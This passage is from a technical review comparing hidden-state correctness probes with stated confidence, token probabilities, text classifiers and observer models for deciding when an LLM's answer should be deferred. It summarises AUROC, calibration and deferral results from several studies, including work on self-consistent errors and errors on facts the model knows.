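where $t_i$ is the later probe's score for question $i$ and $\hat c_i$ is the early estimate. On factual questions this raised the early AUROC from 0.696 to 0.731, compared with 0.756 for the later probe. On logic it rose from 0.628 to 0.696, compared with 0.722. Mathematics gained least, from 0.634 to 0.652, compared with 0.668.

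The method probably helps because the later probe's score carries more information than a right-or-wrong label. It beat ordinary early probes even with 25 training examples. But the later probe had already been trained on the full training set, so an operator would still have to grade every answer in that set.

### Comparisons in which self-report also gets labels

A fairer test uses graded answers both to fit the probe and to recalibrate the model's stated confidence. Sarfati and colleagues ran one on mathematics with a version of Qwen3-8B that they had trained with DCPO, a method that rewards the model separately for its reasoning and for its stated confidence. They fitted the probe on problems from MATH and tested it on 580 answers to 145 harder competition problems. The probe read the hidden state just before the final answer and had an AUROC of 0.929. The next best signal, which was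 based on token probabilities, had an AUROC of 0.865, so stated confidence scored no higher than that. But the recalibrated stated confidence had an ECE of 0.125, slightly better than the probe's 0.143.

Ghosh and colleagues used a semantic entropy probe instead, and calibrated both its scores and the model's confidence labels on graded answers. On 842 questions with both signals, the ECE was almost the same, at 0.034 for the probe and 0.033 for self-report. To see what this hides, they split the Brier score into three parts:

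$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Reliability is a squared calibration error, so lower is better. Resolution measures how much the accuracy of high-scoring and low-scoring groups differs from the overall average, so higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the share of correct answers and is the same for both signals. The probe had a resolution of 0.052 and a Brier score of 0.152, compared with 0.032 and 0.171 for stated confidence. Stated confidence was well calibrated largely because, after the correction, it stayed close to the average accuracy.

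The researchers calibrated each combination of model and question set separately, so some of the resolution of both signals comes from differences between combinations. A score that identified only the combination would have some resolution, even though it couldn't distinguish between answers within that combination. The result also covers only 10 of the 30 combinations, because the others lacked at least one of the signals under study.

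Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, trained Gemma 3 4B's stated confidence directly. Before training, the model stated near-maximum confidence for 97.7% of its answers to trivia questions. For each of 2,000 training questions, Cacioli sampled ten answers and converted the number of correct ones into a target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The paper calls this self-consistency, but counting correct answers requires an answer key, as does training a correctness probe.

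The first attempt, which followed a plan registered in advance, failed. It used only questions on which the model's most common answer was right, so nearly all the targets were high and the model learned to state high confidence. Cacioli then repeated the training with all 2,000 questions. On 1,000 new questions, the signals had these AUROCs:

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence, untrained | 0.554 |
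| Stated confidence, registered training | 0.509 |
| Stated confidence, trained on all questions | 0.774 |
| Probe on the last layer, original model | 0.805 |
| Probe on the middle layer, original model | 0.837 |

The probes and the model were trained on the same 2,000 questions, so their training data match closely, although the probes saw one answer per question and the model saw ten. Training the model cut the last-layer probe's lead over its stated confidence from 0.25 to 0.03. The middle-layer probe was chosen from six because it did best on the test questions, so its score is probably a little too high. A version of the model trained on randomly shuffled targets had an AUROC of 0.501, which rules out the answer format as the cause of the gain.

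Training the model to report its confidence improved its warnings about wrong answers, but its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.7%. The trained model also gave almost every answer a confidence of either 5% or 95%. A system that defers the answers at 5% defers about half of all questions, and 23% of the answers it delivers are wrong. The system cannot use the stated confidence to choose a smaller group to defer. The evidence for better warnings also comes from only one small model, and from a change that Cacioli made after seeing the first result.

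In these fairer comparisons, the probe still ranks answers better than the model's stated confidence does, but by a smaller margin than in the untrained comparisons. Its calibration advantage mostly disappears once the stated confidence gets the same correction.

### Why stated confidence and probes diverge

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, fitted two linear regressions on the hidden states of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The first predicted how often the model answered a question correctly in 50 attempts, and the second predicted the confidence it stated when asked only for a number. For Qwen2.5-7B, the first explained up to 55% of the variation on test questions and the second up to 85%.

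The weight vectors for accuracy and stated confidence were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 at every layer. Moving a hidden state in the direction associated with accuracy would therefore hardly change the predicted stated confidence.

A low cosine is weak evidence by itself, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. Miao and Ungar ran a stronger test by deleting the ten directions that best predicted accuracy from the hidden states. The regression for stated confidence kept 96% to 99% of its explanatory power. When they instead deleted the ten directions that best predicted stated confidence, the accuracy regression kept 72% to 96%. The model thus seems to hold most of the information about its accuracy in a form it does not use when stating its confidence. The separation is incomplete, since the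 closest match between the two sets of directions had a correlation of 0.23 to 0.36 at most layers.

Miao and Ungar also computed each direction as a difference between averages, for instance between cases of high and low stated confidence. When the model rated its confidence without solving the problem, the cosine between the two directions reached 0.26. When the prompt asked for both a rating and a solution, the cosine fell as low as −0.63, so the directions were partly opposed. Miao and Ungar attribute this to interference from reasoning. However, the prompt asked for the rating first, and the hidden states came from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The result is still a reason to ask for confidence in a separate query.

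The team next made the model state the probe's estimate. They added a vector to the hidden states that raises or lowers the stated number, and for each question they chose the strength that would, on average, produce the probe's calibrated estimate. On MATH, the ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. The team had not recalibrated the unmodified numbers on graded answers, so part of this gain may not require a probe.

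This method helps users who see only the model's text, but a deferral system can use the probe's estimate directly. Sarfati and colleagues propose another option as future work, training the model to state what the probe reads. They also ask whether this training would sharpen or degrade the internal signal.

Stated confidence can help predict a model's behavior even when it predicts correctness poorly. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four answer options and measured their confidence. They then asked the same questions with an option to abstain. Confidence based on token probabilities predicted abstention far better than the question's difficulty or wording did. Adding stated confidence improved the prediction in all four models, although it separated right from wrong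 answers less well than token probabilities did. Stated confidence may therefore partly measure how ready the model is to commit to an answer, rather than only whether the answer is correct, which is what a probe learns to predict.

To test whether confidence causally affects abstention, Kumaran and colleagues added a "high confidence" vector to the hidden states of Gemma 3 27B. The model then abstained less often, and adding the opposite vector made it abstain more. The researchers built the vector from questions on which the model strongly or weakly preferred an answer to abstaining, so it may also affect the choice directly. The experiment still supports letting the model decide when to defer, a form of self-report that doesn't require a numerical confidence. Models differ in how often they abstain, and the researchers dropped a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only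 4% of questions.

### Changes during a conversation

Tran found that the probe's score and the model's stated confidence move in different directions after a user replies to an answer. The model answered a factual question, and the user then asked again, agreed, or proposed a right or wrong alternative. Tran fitted a probe on the first answers and applied it unchanged to the later ones.

Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence fell as the conversation went on, even when the user had supplied the right answer and accuracy was rising. The probe's score rose when the model switched to a right answer, but also when it repeated a wrong one. Of 80 trivia questions that the model got wrong twice, the score rose on 79. A system that rescored the answer after the user asked again would become less likely to defer these errors. This pattern held on new questions for Qwen2.5-7B, and there was some evidence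 for it in Llama-3-8B, but it did not hold in four other models.

P(True) did better in one important case, when the user talked the model out of a right answer. It fell by 0.85 on average in that case, but barely changed when the user asked again or agreed. The option to abstain was less useful. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 94% of the questions it had got wrong twice, but also on 62% of those it had got right twice, so abstention has an AUROC of only 0.66 as a deferral signal.

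## Probes compared with signals taken from the output alone

An operator who grades answers to train a probe can use the same grades to train a rejector that uses only the model's output. Reading hidden states is worthwhile only if it improves on the best such rejector.

### Output-only rejectors, from cheap to costly

The length of the answer is the signal that takes the least computation. Kirin (2026) found that length features alone predicted errors on GSM8K with an AUROC of 0.687 (*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*). Much of this predictive power probably came from a limit of 224 generated tokens, which cut some solutions off before they reached an answer. On 600 other GSM8K problems, 60.6% of answers counted as correct under that limit. When the limit was doubled, 94.2% of the answers that a program could read were correct.

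To use token probabilities, the system has to combine them into one score. Multiplying them penalizes long answers. Four tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.66, while 20 tokens with 0.95 each give only 0.36. Averaging avoids this but can hide a single doubtful token. If 19 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and one has 0.2, the geometric mean is still 0.91, even if the doubtful token is the name that decides whether the answer is right. In *Language Model Cascades*, Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024) therefore trained a rejector on the individual token uncertainties. The rejector did better than a single sum or average, and adding hidden-state embeddings improved it further.

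A related signal is token entropy, $-\sum_v p_v \ln p_v$, where $p_v$ is the probability that token $v$ comes next. It is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. Unlike semantic entropy, it needs no sampled answers, but it doesn't distinguish uncertainty about wording from uncertainty about facts.

A text classifier takes more work. The simplest kind uses TF-IDF, which counts the words in a text and gives rare words more weight. A stronger kind, such as FrugalGPT's scorer, is a small language model fine-tuned on graded questions and answers. Measuring disagreement among sampled answers, as semantic entropy does, usually takes the most computation.

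### How to measure what hidden states add

A fair comparison requires training the rejector and the probe on the same graded answers and testing both on the same new ones. Training matters most for a rejector with several features, because it has to learn how much weight to give each.

Comparing the two AUROCs answers only part of the question. A rejector and a probe that both score 0.75 may catch the same errors or different ones. The operator can find out by training a third classifier on both sets of inputs and computing

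$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}(\text{rejector and hidden states}) - \text{AUROC}(\text{rejector})$$

If $\Delta$ is close to zero, the hidden states are redundant for ranking, however well the probe does alone.

A paired bootstrap shows how far chance could explain the difference between the two classifiers' scores. It draws a new test set at random from the original, with repeats allowed, scores both classifiers on it, and records the difference. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the differences form a 95% confidence interval. A draw with unusually hard questions tends to lower both scores, so the difference varies less than if each classifier had its own draw.

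The way a developer combines the inputs can distort $\Delta$. Kirin first joined 24,576 hidden-state values to a few surface features, such as answer length, and compressed them with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the data vary most. The surface features got about 0.01% of the weight, so the "combined" classifier scored the same as the probe alone. Kirin later compressed only the hidden states and added the surface features afterwards.

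Choosing the best layer can also make a probe look better than it is. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, took the best of 29 layers for each probe but the best of only four text classifiers. When Kazei shuffled the labels, which removes any real signal, this choice could still give the probe a lead of about one percentage point over the text classifiers.

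### Token probability and entropy

*Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026) reports a paired comparison between a probe and token entropy. The target was whether an irrelevant detail lowers the model's confidence in the right answer, rather than whether the answer is correct. One problem is to find the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 m/s, with the floor area of the laboratory included as an irrelevant detail. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct correctly answered 36 joules whether the floor area was 10, 20, 40 or 80 square metres, but the probability it gave to that answer was lower by a factor of 2.8 with 80 square metres than with 10.

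The team built 155 groups of four problems like these and used algebra software to prove that the detail could not affect the answer. They called a group "sensitive" if changing the detail lowered the log-probability of the right answer by at least 0.5 nats. The table shows how well each signal predicted sensitivity for 135 groups, 70 of them sensitive.

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe trained on correctness | 0.766 |
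| Probe trained on sensitivity | 0.760 |
| Token entropy, fitted on the same labels | 0.727 |
| Nine non-activation features combined | 0.705 |
| Comparing the outputs for two versions | 0.668 |
| TF-IDF on the question | 0.651 |
| Text classifier on the written reasoning | 0.599 |
| Agreement among sampled answers | 0.537 |
| Language model as judge, no training | 0.480 |

The sensitivity probe led fitted entropy by 0.033, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.141, so either signal could be the better one. Resolving a lead of that size would take roughly 1,400 groups, because the interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of groups. The probe had a slightly better Brier score, 0.204 against 0.214, but with a cut-off that flagged 10% of the stable groups, it missed 50 of the 70 sensitive ones, while entropy missed 45.

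Adding hidden states to the nine combined features raised the AUROC by 0.067, to 0.772, with an interval from −0.001 to 0.137. This gain probably overstates what hidden states add, because the nine features together did worse than entropy alone. The gain over entropy was 0.045. Mishra and colleagues also reported the best of 28 layers without correcting for the selection, which favored the probe.

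The low scores at the bottom of the table provide little information about ordinary errors. A model can be sensitive to a detail and still answer correctly every time, in which case its sampled answers all agree.

Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, measured how much of a probe's signal overlaps with output confidence. The target was the model's loss on each token of ordinary text, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Carmichael computed the correlation between probe score and loss before and after controlling for confidence. With one control variable, the partial correlation is

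$$\rho_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{\rho_{xy}-\rho_{xz}\,\rho_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{xz}^2)(1-\rho_{yz}^2)}}$$

where $x$ is the probe score, $y$ the loss and $z$ the confidence. Suppose the probe score has a correlation of 0.5 with loss and −0.6 with confidence, and that loss and confidence have a correlation of −0.7. The partial correlation is then only 0.14, so most of the apparent signal was confidence.

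For GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the rank correlation fell from 0.514 to 0.289 after Carmichael controlled for the highest next-token probability and the size of the hidden state, and to 0.211 after token entropy was added as a third control. Across 14 models, the first two controls removed 60% of the correlation on average, with a range of 44% to 76%. Some signal remains in GPT-2 after all three controls, but the raw correlation greatly overstates it.

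How much of the signal remains depends on the model. Carmichael compared models from the Pythia family, which share a training recipe but differ in shape. Three training runs with 24 layers and 16 attention heads had partial correlations of about 0.10, below the 0.15 that Carmichael treats as detectable. Six other configurations had values from 0.21 to 0.38. Early in training, the signal was present both in a model that kept it and in one that lost it, so the second model must have lost it later, while getting better at predicting text. Shape does not explain all the differences, because Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same number of layers and heads but different results. An operator therefore cannot assume that a gain found with one model will carry over to another.

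Neither of these experiments tested predictions of whether an answer is right. Kirin did, using Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter looped model that runs the same layers four times for each token. The questions came from a synthetic set called Horizon Logic. For each question, the model has to label a statement "true", "false" or "unknown" on the basis of a short list of facts and rules. The rejector used the answer's length, the mean and minimum token log-probability, and whether the answer had hit the token limit. On 680 questions, it had an AUROC of 0.652, while a probe on the hidden states had 0.763, a lead of 0.111 (interval 0.056 to 0.169).

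This lead also improved deferral. When the system deferred the lowest-scoring 30% of answers, 92.6% of the delivered answers were correct with the probe and 88.4% with the rejector. Both signals covered the text up to the line with the final answer. By then the reasoning had often stated the conclusion, so the probe was partly checking an answer rather than predicting one. Such a check is still useful for a system that decides whether to defer after the model has answered.

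Part of the lead may come from question difficulty. On 599 new questions the lead was 0.095, but it fell to 0.032, with an interval that included zero, after Kirin gave the rejector the prompt length and the number of reasoning steps required. The same change had little effect on the lead on the original 680 questions.

Probes also mostly outperformed token probabilities in the experiments by Phillips and colleagues and in the deferral tests of HARISSA. However, each baseline was a single number, and a rejector trained on several token-level features would be a harder test.

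### The text of the question

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that a classifier given only the question outperformed their probe on familiar trivia but did worse than the probe on several new kinds of question. Kazei ran a similar check on three small models, using prefill probes and ConfabQA, a set of 784 questions.

Many of these questions concern events after the models' training data ended. Qwen3-1.7B got 47.3% of the earlier questions right but 19.5% of the later ones, so a probe can predict many errors just by recognizing the year in the question. Kazei therefore compared each probe with the strongest of four text-based classifiers. The classifier given the most information received the question's subject and expected difficulty, which an operator would not have for a new question.

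The table shows how much more accurate the probe was than the strongest classifier, in percentage points. The figures for TriviaQA and for PopQA, which asks about both famous and obscure subjects, are averages over random samples in which half the answers were right. Kazei did not run this test on Gemma.

| Prediction | Questions | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or not | ConfabQA | 2.4 | a few points | a few points |
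| Right or not | PopQA | 4.4 | – | 24.9 |
| Right or not | TriviaQA | 9.6 | – | 21.3 |
| Refusal or wrong answer | ConfabQA | 7.4 | 16.3 | 2.2 |

For Qwen3-1.7B on ConfabQA, the probe's gain in predicting correctness was within the variation between test folds. On the obscure questions alone, the probe did 2.5 points worse than the best text classifier. The results for Llama are much better evidence for the probe. When Kazei removed the refusals, the probe kept most of its gain, with 20.8 points remaining on PopQA and 17.7 on TriviaQA. Model size does not seem to explain this gain, since the probe gained only 5.8 points on PopQA with the larger Qwen3-4B. Kazei suspects the cause is a stage of Llama 3's training in which the model learns to refuse questions it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly.

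Kazei's classifiers had no access to token probabilities, so even the gain for Llama may largely reflect output confidence. Carmichael found no detectable signal beyond confidence in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, although the target was next-token loss rather than answer correctness. Repeating Kazei's comparison with token entropy among the baseline features would show whether the two results conflict.

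The refusal results suggest that the probe predicts refusals better than the question's text does, but probably no better than the output does. Refusals by Qwen3-1.7B nearly always begin "As of my knowledge cutoff", and the tokens that best matched the probe's direction were all versions of "as". When Kazei pushed the hidden state in that direction, the model almost always began with refusal words, but only about a third of the answers ended as refusals. Forcing the same opening words without changing the hidden state produced about the same share of refusals. A system that looks at the first generated token, or its predicted probabilities, should therefore detect most upcoming refusals without a probe. The probe also helps less with confident mistakes, where deferral matters most because users can't recognize them as they can a refusal.

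### The text of the answer

A text classifier that reads the beginning of the answer as well as the prompt has more information than one that reads only the prompt. Kirin tested how well such classifiers do when they stop reading at the same token as the probe. The probe read the hidden states for the prompt and the first 48 generated tokens, and Kirin excluded answers that had already stated a conclusion by then. Kirin used two sets of Horizon Logic questions. In the first set, 45 of the 412 held-out answers were wrong, and in the second, 59 of 735 were.

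| Set | Baseline | Baseline AUROC | Gain from hidden states (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Token log-probabilities | 0.515 | 0.243 (0.129 to 0.365) |
| First | TF-IDF on the same text | 0.641 | 0.118 (0.032 to 0.206) |
| First | Fine-tuned DeBERTa on the same text | 0.770 | −0.012 (−0.081 to 0.054) |
| Second | Token log-probabilities | 0.530 | 0.153 (0.047 to 0.259) |
| Second | Token log-probabilities and question features | 0.681 | 0.053 (−0.006 to 0.109) |

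The last row shows the gain from adding hidden states to the baseline, and the other rows show the probe's lead when each classifier is used alone. The gain over token probabilities looks large, but a fine-tuned language model given the same text does as well as the probe. Text classifiers can be unstable, though, when they have few errors to learn from. When Kirin graded each answer by the first conclusion it stated instead of the last, DeBERTa's AUROC fell from 0.770 to 0.523, while the probe's rose slightly to 0.777. A second fine-tuned classifier, based on Qwen2.5-1.5B, had reached only 0.552 under the original grading.

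The question features in the last row include the number of facts and rules, the number of reasoning steps and which option is correct. An operator would not know the correct option, so this baseline is stronger than any a deployed system could use. It is still a useful control because the hidden states also contain information about the correct option, which a probe could use to exploit differences in accuracy between "true", "false" and "unknown" questions.

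Kirin controlled for question difficulty by comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question. On the second set, the probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 held-out pairs, while token probabilities and question features did so in 52%. The hidden states therefore contain information beyond question difficulty. But TF-IDF on the same text reached 75%, and the fine-tuned DeBERTa reached 72%, so much of the same information is in the visible words.

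The probe's success within questions also depended on which answer reached its conclusion first. In most pairs the wrong answer did, and the probe chose correctly in 76% of those pairs, compared with 52% of the rest. A model may write differently from the start when it is going to conclude early, and both a probe and a text classifier could detect that difference. Kirin found no clear signal within questions on GSM8K or for a second version of the model, so the result is limited to one kind of problem and one model.

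### Hidden states of another model

A text classifier can use hidden states if they come from a model that the operator controls. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) had a separate "observer" model read the source documents, the question and the finished answer without generating anything. They averaged the observer's middle-layer hidden states over the answer's tokens and fitted a logistic regression to these averages. The acting model supplies only text, so the method counts as an output-only rejector as well as a probe.

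The team tried to predict whether the source documents support everything in an answer. They used RAGTruth, a collection of answers by six models with human labels for unsupported passages. They trained on 15,090 answers and tested on 2,700.

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Asking the 3-billion-parameter observer directly | 0.661 |
| MiniCheck, a model trained to check claims against a source | 0.663 |
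| LettuceDetect, fine-tuned to mark unsupported passages | 0.864 |
| Probe on a 3-billion-parameter observer | 0.879 |
| Probe on a 14-billion-parameter observer | 0.894 |
| LettuceDetect and the larger probe, averaged | 0.924 |

LettuceDetect is the fairest comparison because it was trained on the same collection of labeled answers. The larger probe scored 0.030 higher, with an interval from 0.015 to 0.045. Some of this difference may come from the observer's size, since LettuceDetect has only 0.4 billion parameters. The gain from averaging the two detectors is larger, so they must catch partly different errors. The gap between the probe and the prompted observer is less informative, because the team wrote only one prompt and did not tune it, while the probe was trained on thousands of labels.

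Differences between the six models also raise these AUROCs. The models' rates of unsupported answers range from 9.3% to 55.8%, so a detector can score higher by recognizing text from an unreliable model. When Rathmayr and colleagues measured AUROC separately for each model and averaged the results, the larger probe scored 0.857, LettuceDetect 0.826 and the combination 0.896.

The method works for models that an operator can reach only through an API. For answers by GPT-4, the probe had an AUROC of 0.811. The probe also does not need to be retrained for each acting model. Leaving one of the six models out of the training data changed the AUROC for that model's answers by no more than about 0.02. The observer adds 60 to 198 milliseconds per answer on a data-centre GPU, a delay that a probe on the acting model's own states avoids.

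An operator can therefore detect unsupported answers without the acting model's hidden states. How much accuracy those states would add is unknown, because the team did not fit probes to them on the same data. The conclusion may also apply only to this target, since an observer can find unsupported claims by checking each answer against the source documents. When a model answers from memory, the observer may lack the fact and cannot tell whether the acting model had it. In the comparison by Kadavath and colleagues, two models each predicted their own success slightly better than the other's, which suggests that the acting model's own states have some advantage for answers from memory.

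### Probes on safety classifiers

A probe has a clearer advantage over output confidence when the operator's definition of an error differs from what the model learned in training. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, studied classifiers that judge whether an exchange with a chatbot is safe. An operator's policy may be stricter or looser than the one the classifier learned, so the classifier can be confident in a verdict the operator considers wrong. Its confidence then gives little warning of the error. Its hidden states may still contain the features the operator's policy depends on, because the classifier started as a general language model.

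Sandoval and Topcu trained probes to predict whether each verdict matched the operator's policy, using labels from GPT-5-Nano, which applied that policy to each exchange. They fitted one probe for "safe" verdicts and another for "unsafe" ones. A single linear probe has trouble with both because the same feature needs weights with opposite signs. If the hidden state suggests harmful content, a "safe" verdict is more likely to be wrong but an "unsafe" verdict is more likely to be right. Using two probes improved agreement with the policy in all 60 paired comparisons. Single correctness probes for other yes–no decisions could have the same problem.

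Across three classifiers and two datasets, the probes had AUROCs between 0.936 and 0.961 and were well calibrated. The system reversed a verdict when the probe gave it less than a 50% chance of being right. These reversals caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe items that the classifiers had missed. In the best case, agreement with the policy rose from 78.7% to 92.0%.

Deferring can be better than reversing a verdict. Reversing a verdict that is right with probability $q$ has an expected loss of $q$. If $q = 0.3$ and deferring has a loss of $m+r = 0.25$, reversing is better than delivering, but deferring is better than both.

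These results are strong evidence that the hidden states contain information the verdict does not use, but not that an operator has to read the hidden states. The labels came from a language model that was given only text, so a text classifier with enough training data could learn the same policy. That would require running a second model on every exchange, while each of Sandoval and Topcu's probes adds only a few thousand weights to a classifier that already runs.

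### Agreement among samples

Kirin also had the model answer each question four times, and gave the rejector each finished answer's length, token probabilities and token entropy, the number of other answers that agreed with it, and the question features. Kirin then averaged the error among delivered answers over all deferral rates. Adding the early probe's score to the rejector's inputs changed this average by −0.0004 on the logic questions and 0.0004 on GSM8K, and both intervals included zero.

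The probe read only 48 tokens of each answer, while the rejector had information about four complete answers. The result does not rule out a gain from a probe on the answer state. It also doesn't show that agreement alone made the probe redundant, because the rejector had many other features. Even when every other readable sample agreed with a logic answer, the probe separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.69, though only 36 of these 1,855 answers were wrong.

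There is no evidence that an early probe improves the decision when a system can wait for several samples. When a system generates a single answer, the first baseline for a probe is a rejector trained on answer length, token probabilities and features of the question, since these take almost no extra computation. Hidden states often improve on token probabilities alone, but the gain over the full set of features can be small and varies between models. For some tasks, a fine-tuned text classifier or an observer probe can match a probe on the acting model. Neither needs access to the acting model's internals, but both require running another model on every answer.

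## Confident errors and what the hidden states reveal about them

The hardest case for a deferral system is a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times out of ten. Semantic entropy is then zero and token probabilities are usually high, so a signal based on uncertainty marks the answer as safe. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) drew 15 more samples for every wrong answer and called the error self-consistent if all of them had the same meaning as the original. The table shows AUROCs for separating each type of error from right answers, across four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and two sets of science and trivia questions.

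| Signal | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| P(True) | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Correctness probe | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |

Semantic entropy fails almost entirely because of how the errors were selected. They were chosen because the samples agree, so they can hardly look more uncertain than right answers. The probe's result is more informative. The probe does worse on self-consistent errors but stays well above chance. But Tan and colleagues trained a separate probe for each column, so a probe trained on all errors together might do worse on the self-consistent ones.

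These errors also persist as models grow. On the science questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many or slightly more self-consistent errors.

### Three causes

A model can repeat a wrong answer because it never learned the fact, learned a falsehood, or encodes the right fact but gives a different answer.

A model that never learned a fact has little stored information about its subject and has to guess. The guess can still be the same every time if one answer is much more likely than the rest, as when someone with a French name seems likely to speak French. A probe should be able to detect from the hidden states that the model recalled little about the subject.

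A model that learned a falsehood probably recalls it the same way it recalls a truth, so nothing in that process would mark the answer as false. A probe could catch the error only by detecting something that tends to accompany falsehoods, such as a type of question the model often gets wrong.

If a model answers incorrectly despite having stored the right fact, its hidden states may contain traces of both the right answer and the wrong one. A probe could detect that conflict, but only if the prompt activates the right fact.

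### Missing facts and false associations

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tested whether errors based on learned associations look different from right answers. They had Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete 12,293 factual sentences, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". They then blocked attention from the subject's name to later tokens and measured how much the predicted next word changed. If $P$ and $Q$ are the predicted probabilities before and after blocking, and $M$ is their average, the change is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

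$$\text{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_v P_v \ln\frac{P_v}{M_v} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_v Q_v \ln\frac{Q_v}{M_v}$$

The divergence is 0 if blocking changes nothing and 0.69 if the two predictions have no words in common. Cheang and colleagues called an error "associated" if its divergence exceeded the average for right answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. Answering "Chicago" for Obama's birthplace would be an associated error, because "Obama" and "Chicago" often appear together in training data. About 16% of Llama's errors were associated. The table gives AUROCs for separating each type of error from right answers.

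| Signal | Associated, Llama | Associated, Mistral | Unassociated, Llama | Unassociated, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Answer probability | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Subject's popularity on Wikipedia | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

When a model recalls a fact, its early layers gather information about the subject, attention in the middle layers carries it to the end of the sentence, and later layers turn it into a word. Associated errors arose through the same process. In unassociated errors, less information about the subject reached the end of the sentence, and the model spread its probability over many answers. The probe therefore worked best on unassociated errors, which answer probability already detects fairly well.

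Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling stored knowledge, rather than whether the answer is true. Their data support this for unassociated errors, although sorting the errors by dependence on the subject guaranteed some difference that a probe could detect. The result for associated errors is harder to interpret because this group can include both learned falsehoods and facts that the model knows but fails to produce. For example, a model that answers "Chicago" might answer "Honolulu" if the question were worded differently. The last-token probe used hidden states from the last layer, so a probe on a middle layer might exceed 0.69.

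Associated errors are more common for well-known subjects. When subjects were divided into three popularity levels, these errors made up about 29% of Llama's errors at the highest level but only about 1% at the lowest. If users ask mostly about well-known subjects, a probe will probably miss more errors than its average on obscure subjects suggests.

There is also evidence that probes can detect falsehoods a model has learned. On the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, *The Confidence Manifold* reports AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.92 for probes, far higher than for semantic entropy. The average entropy was 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, so the model was nearly as consistent when it was wrong. But a probe could score well by recognizing what popular myths look like, which would help with similar questions but not with false facts that don't resemble those myths. A probe fitted on prewritten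 texts may also fail on the model's own answers, as happened in the pilot by Lee and colleagues.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, tested whether a model could ever reach the right answer to questions it got wrong. They reworded each question up to 30 times and varied the instructions and sampling settings. If any version produced the right answer, they classed the error as recoverable. With ten rewordings and instructions that asked only for an answer, 62% of errors were recoverable. In another 36%, the model never gave the right answer and never expressed doubt. When the researchers added an instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain, this second group shrank to 4%, because the model expressed doubt in at least one version of most of these questions. Many errors may therefore look confident because the prompt did not ask the model to express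 doubt.

Among uncertainty-based methods, those that read internal states were best at detecting unrecoverable errors, and they detected them more often than recoverable ones. This fits the prediction that a missing fact leaves a trace in the hidden states. But only four methods read internal states, and an unrecoverable error can also come from a falsehood the model learned, not a missing fact. The few errors that the model still asserted after being invited to express doubt were harder to detect. Seven uncertainty-based methods missed half of them on average.

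When the acting model's hidden states do not show that its answer is false, the hidden states of a second model that never learned the falsehood might. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues therefore added an observer probe on a second model and averaged the two probes' scores, with weights chosen on held-out data. This raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. In one test, a probe on the 70-billion-parameter model alone scored 0.874, compared with 0.825 for a probe on the 7-billion-parameter acting model. An operator who can run the larger model on every answer could instead have it answer the questions, but the experiment does not compare the two uses.

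### Errors on facts the model knows

In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) sorted errors by whether the model knew the right answer and whether it was certain of the wrong one. They asked Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B each question six times, and treated a fact as known if all six answers were right and unknown if none was. The unknown category includes both cases where the model lacks the fact and cases where it has learned a falsehood.

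They then changed the prompt and looked for errors on the known facts. Some prompts asked for accuracy, some imitated an unsure speaker, and others resembled ordinary requests. The models got between 3.7% and 13.9% of the known facts wrong. For example, Llama correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" when the prompt asked for truthful and accurate responses.

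Simhi and colleagues checked the sorting by adding a vector that moved the hidden states towards those of right answers. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13% to 21% of errors on known facts but only 5% to 7% of errors on unknown ones. The difference supports the idea that the right fact is often still available inside the model when it gives a wrong answer.

The models made between 9% and 43% of their errors on known facts with high certainty. The share depended on the model, the questions and the measure of certainty, which was token probability, the probability gap between the top two tokens or semantic entropy. These high-certainty errors recurred across different prompts more often than randomly selected errors did, so they are not just noise in the certainty score.

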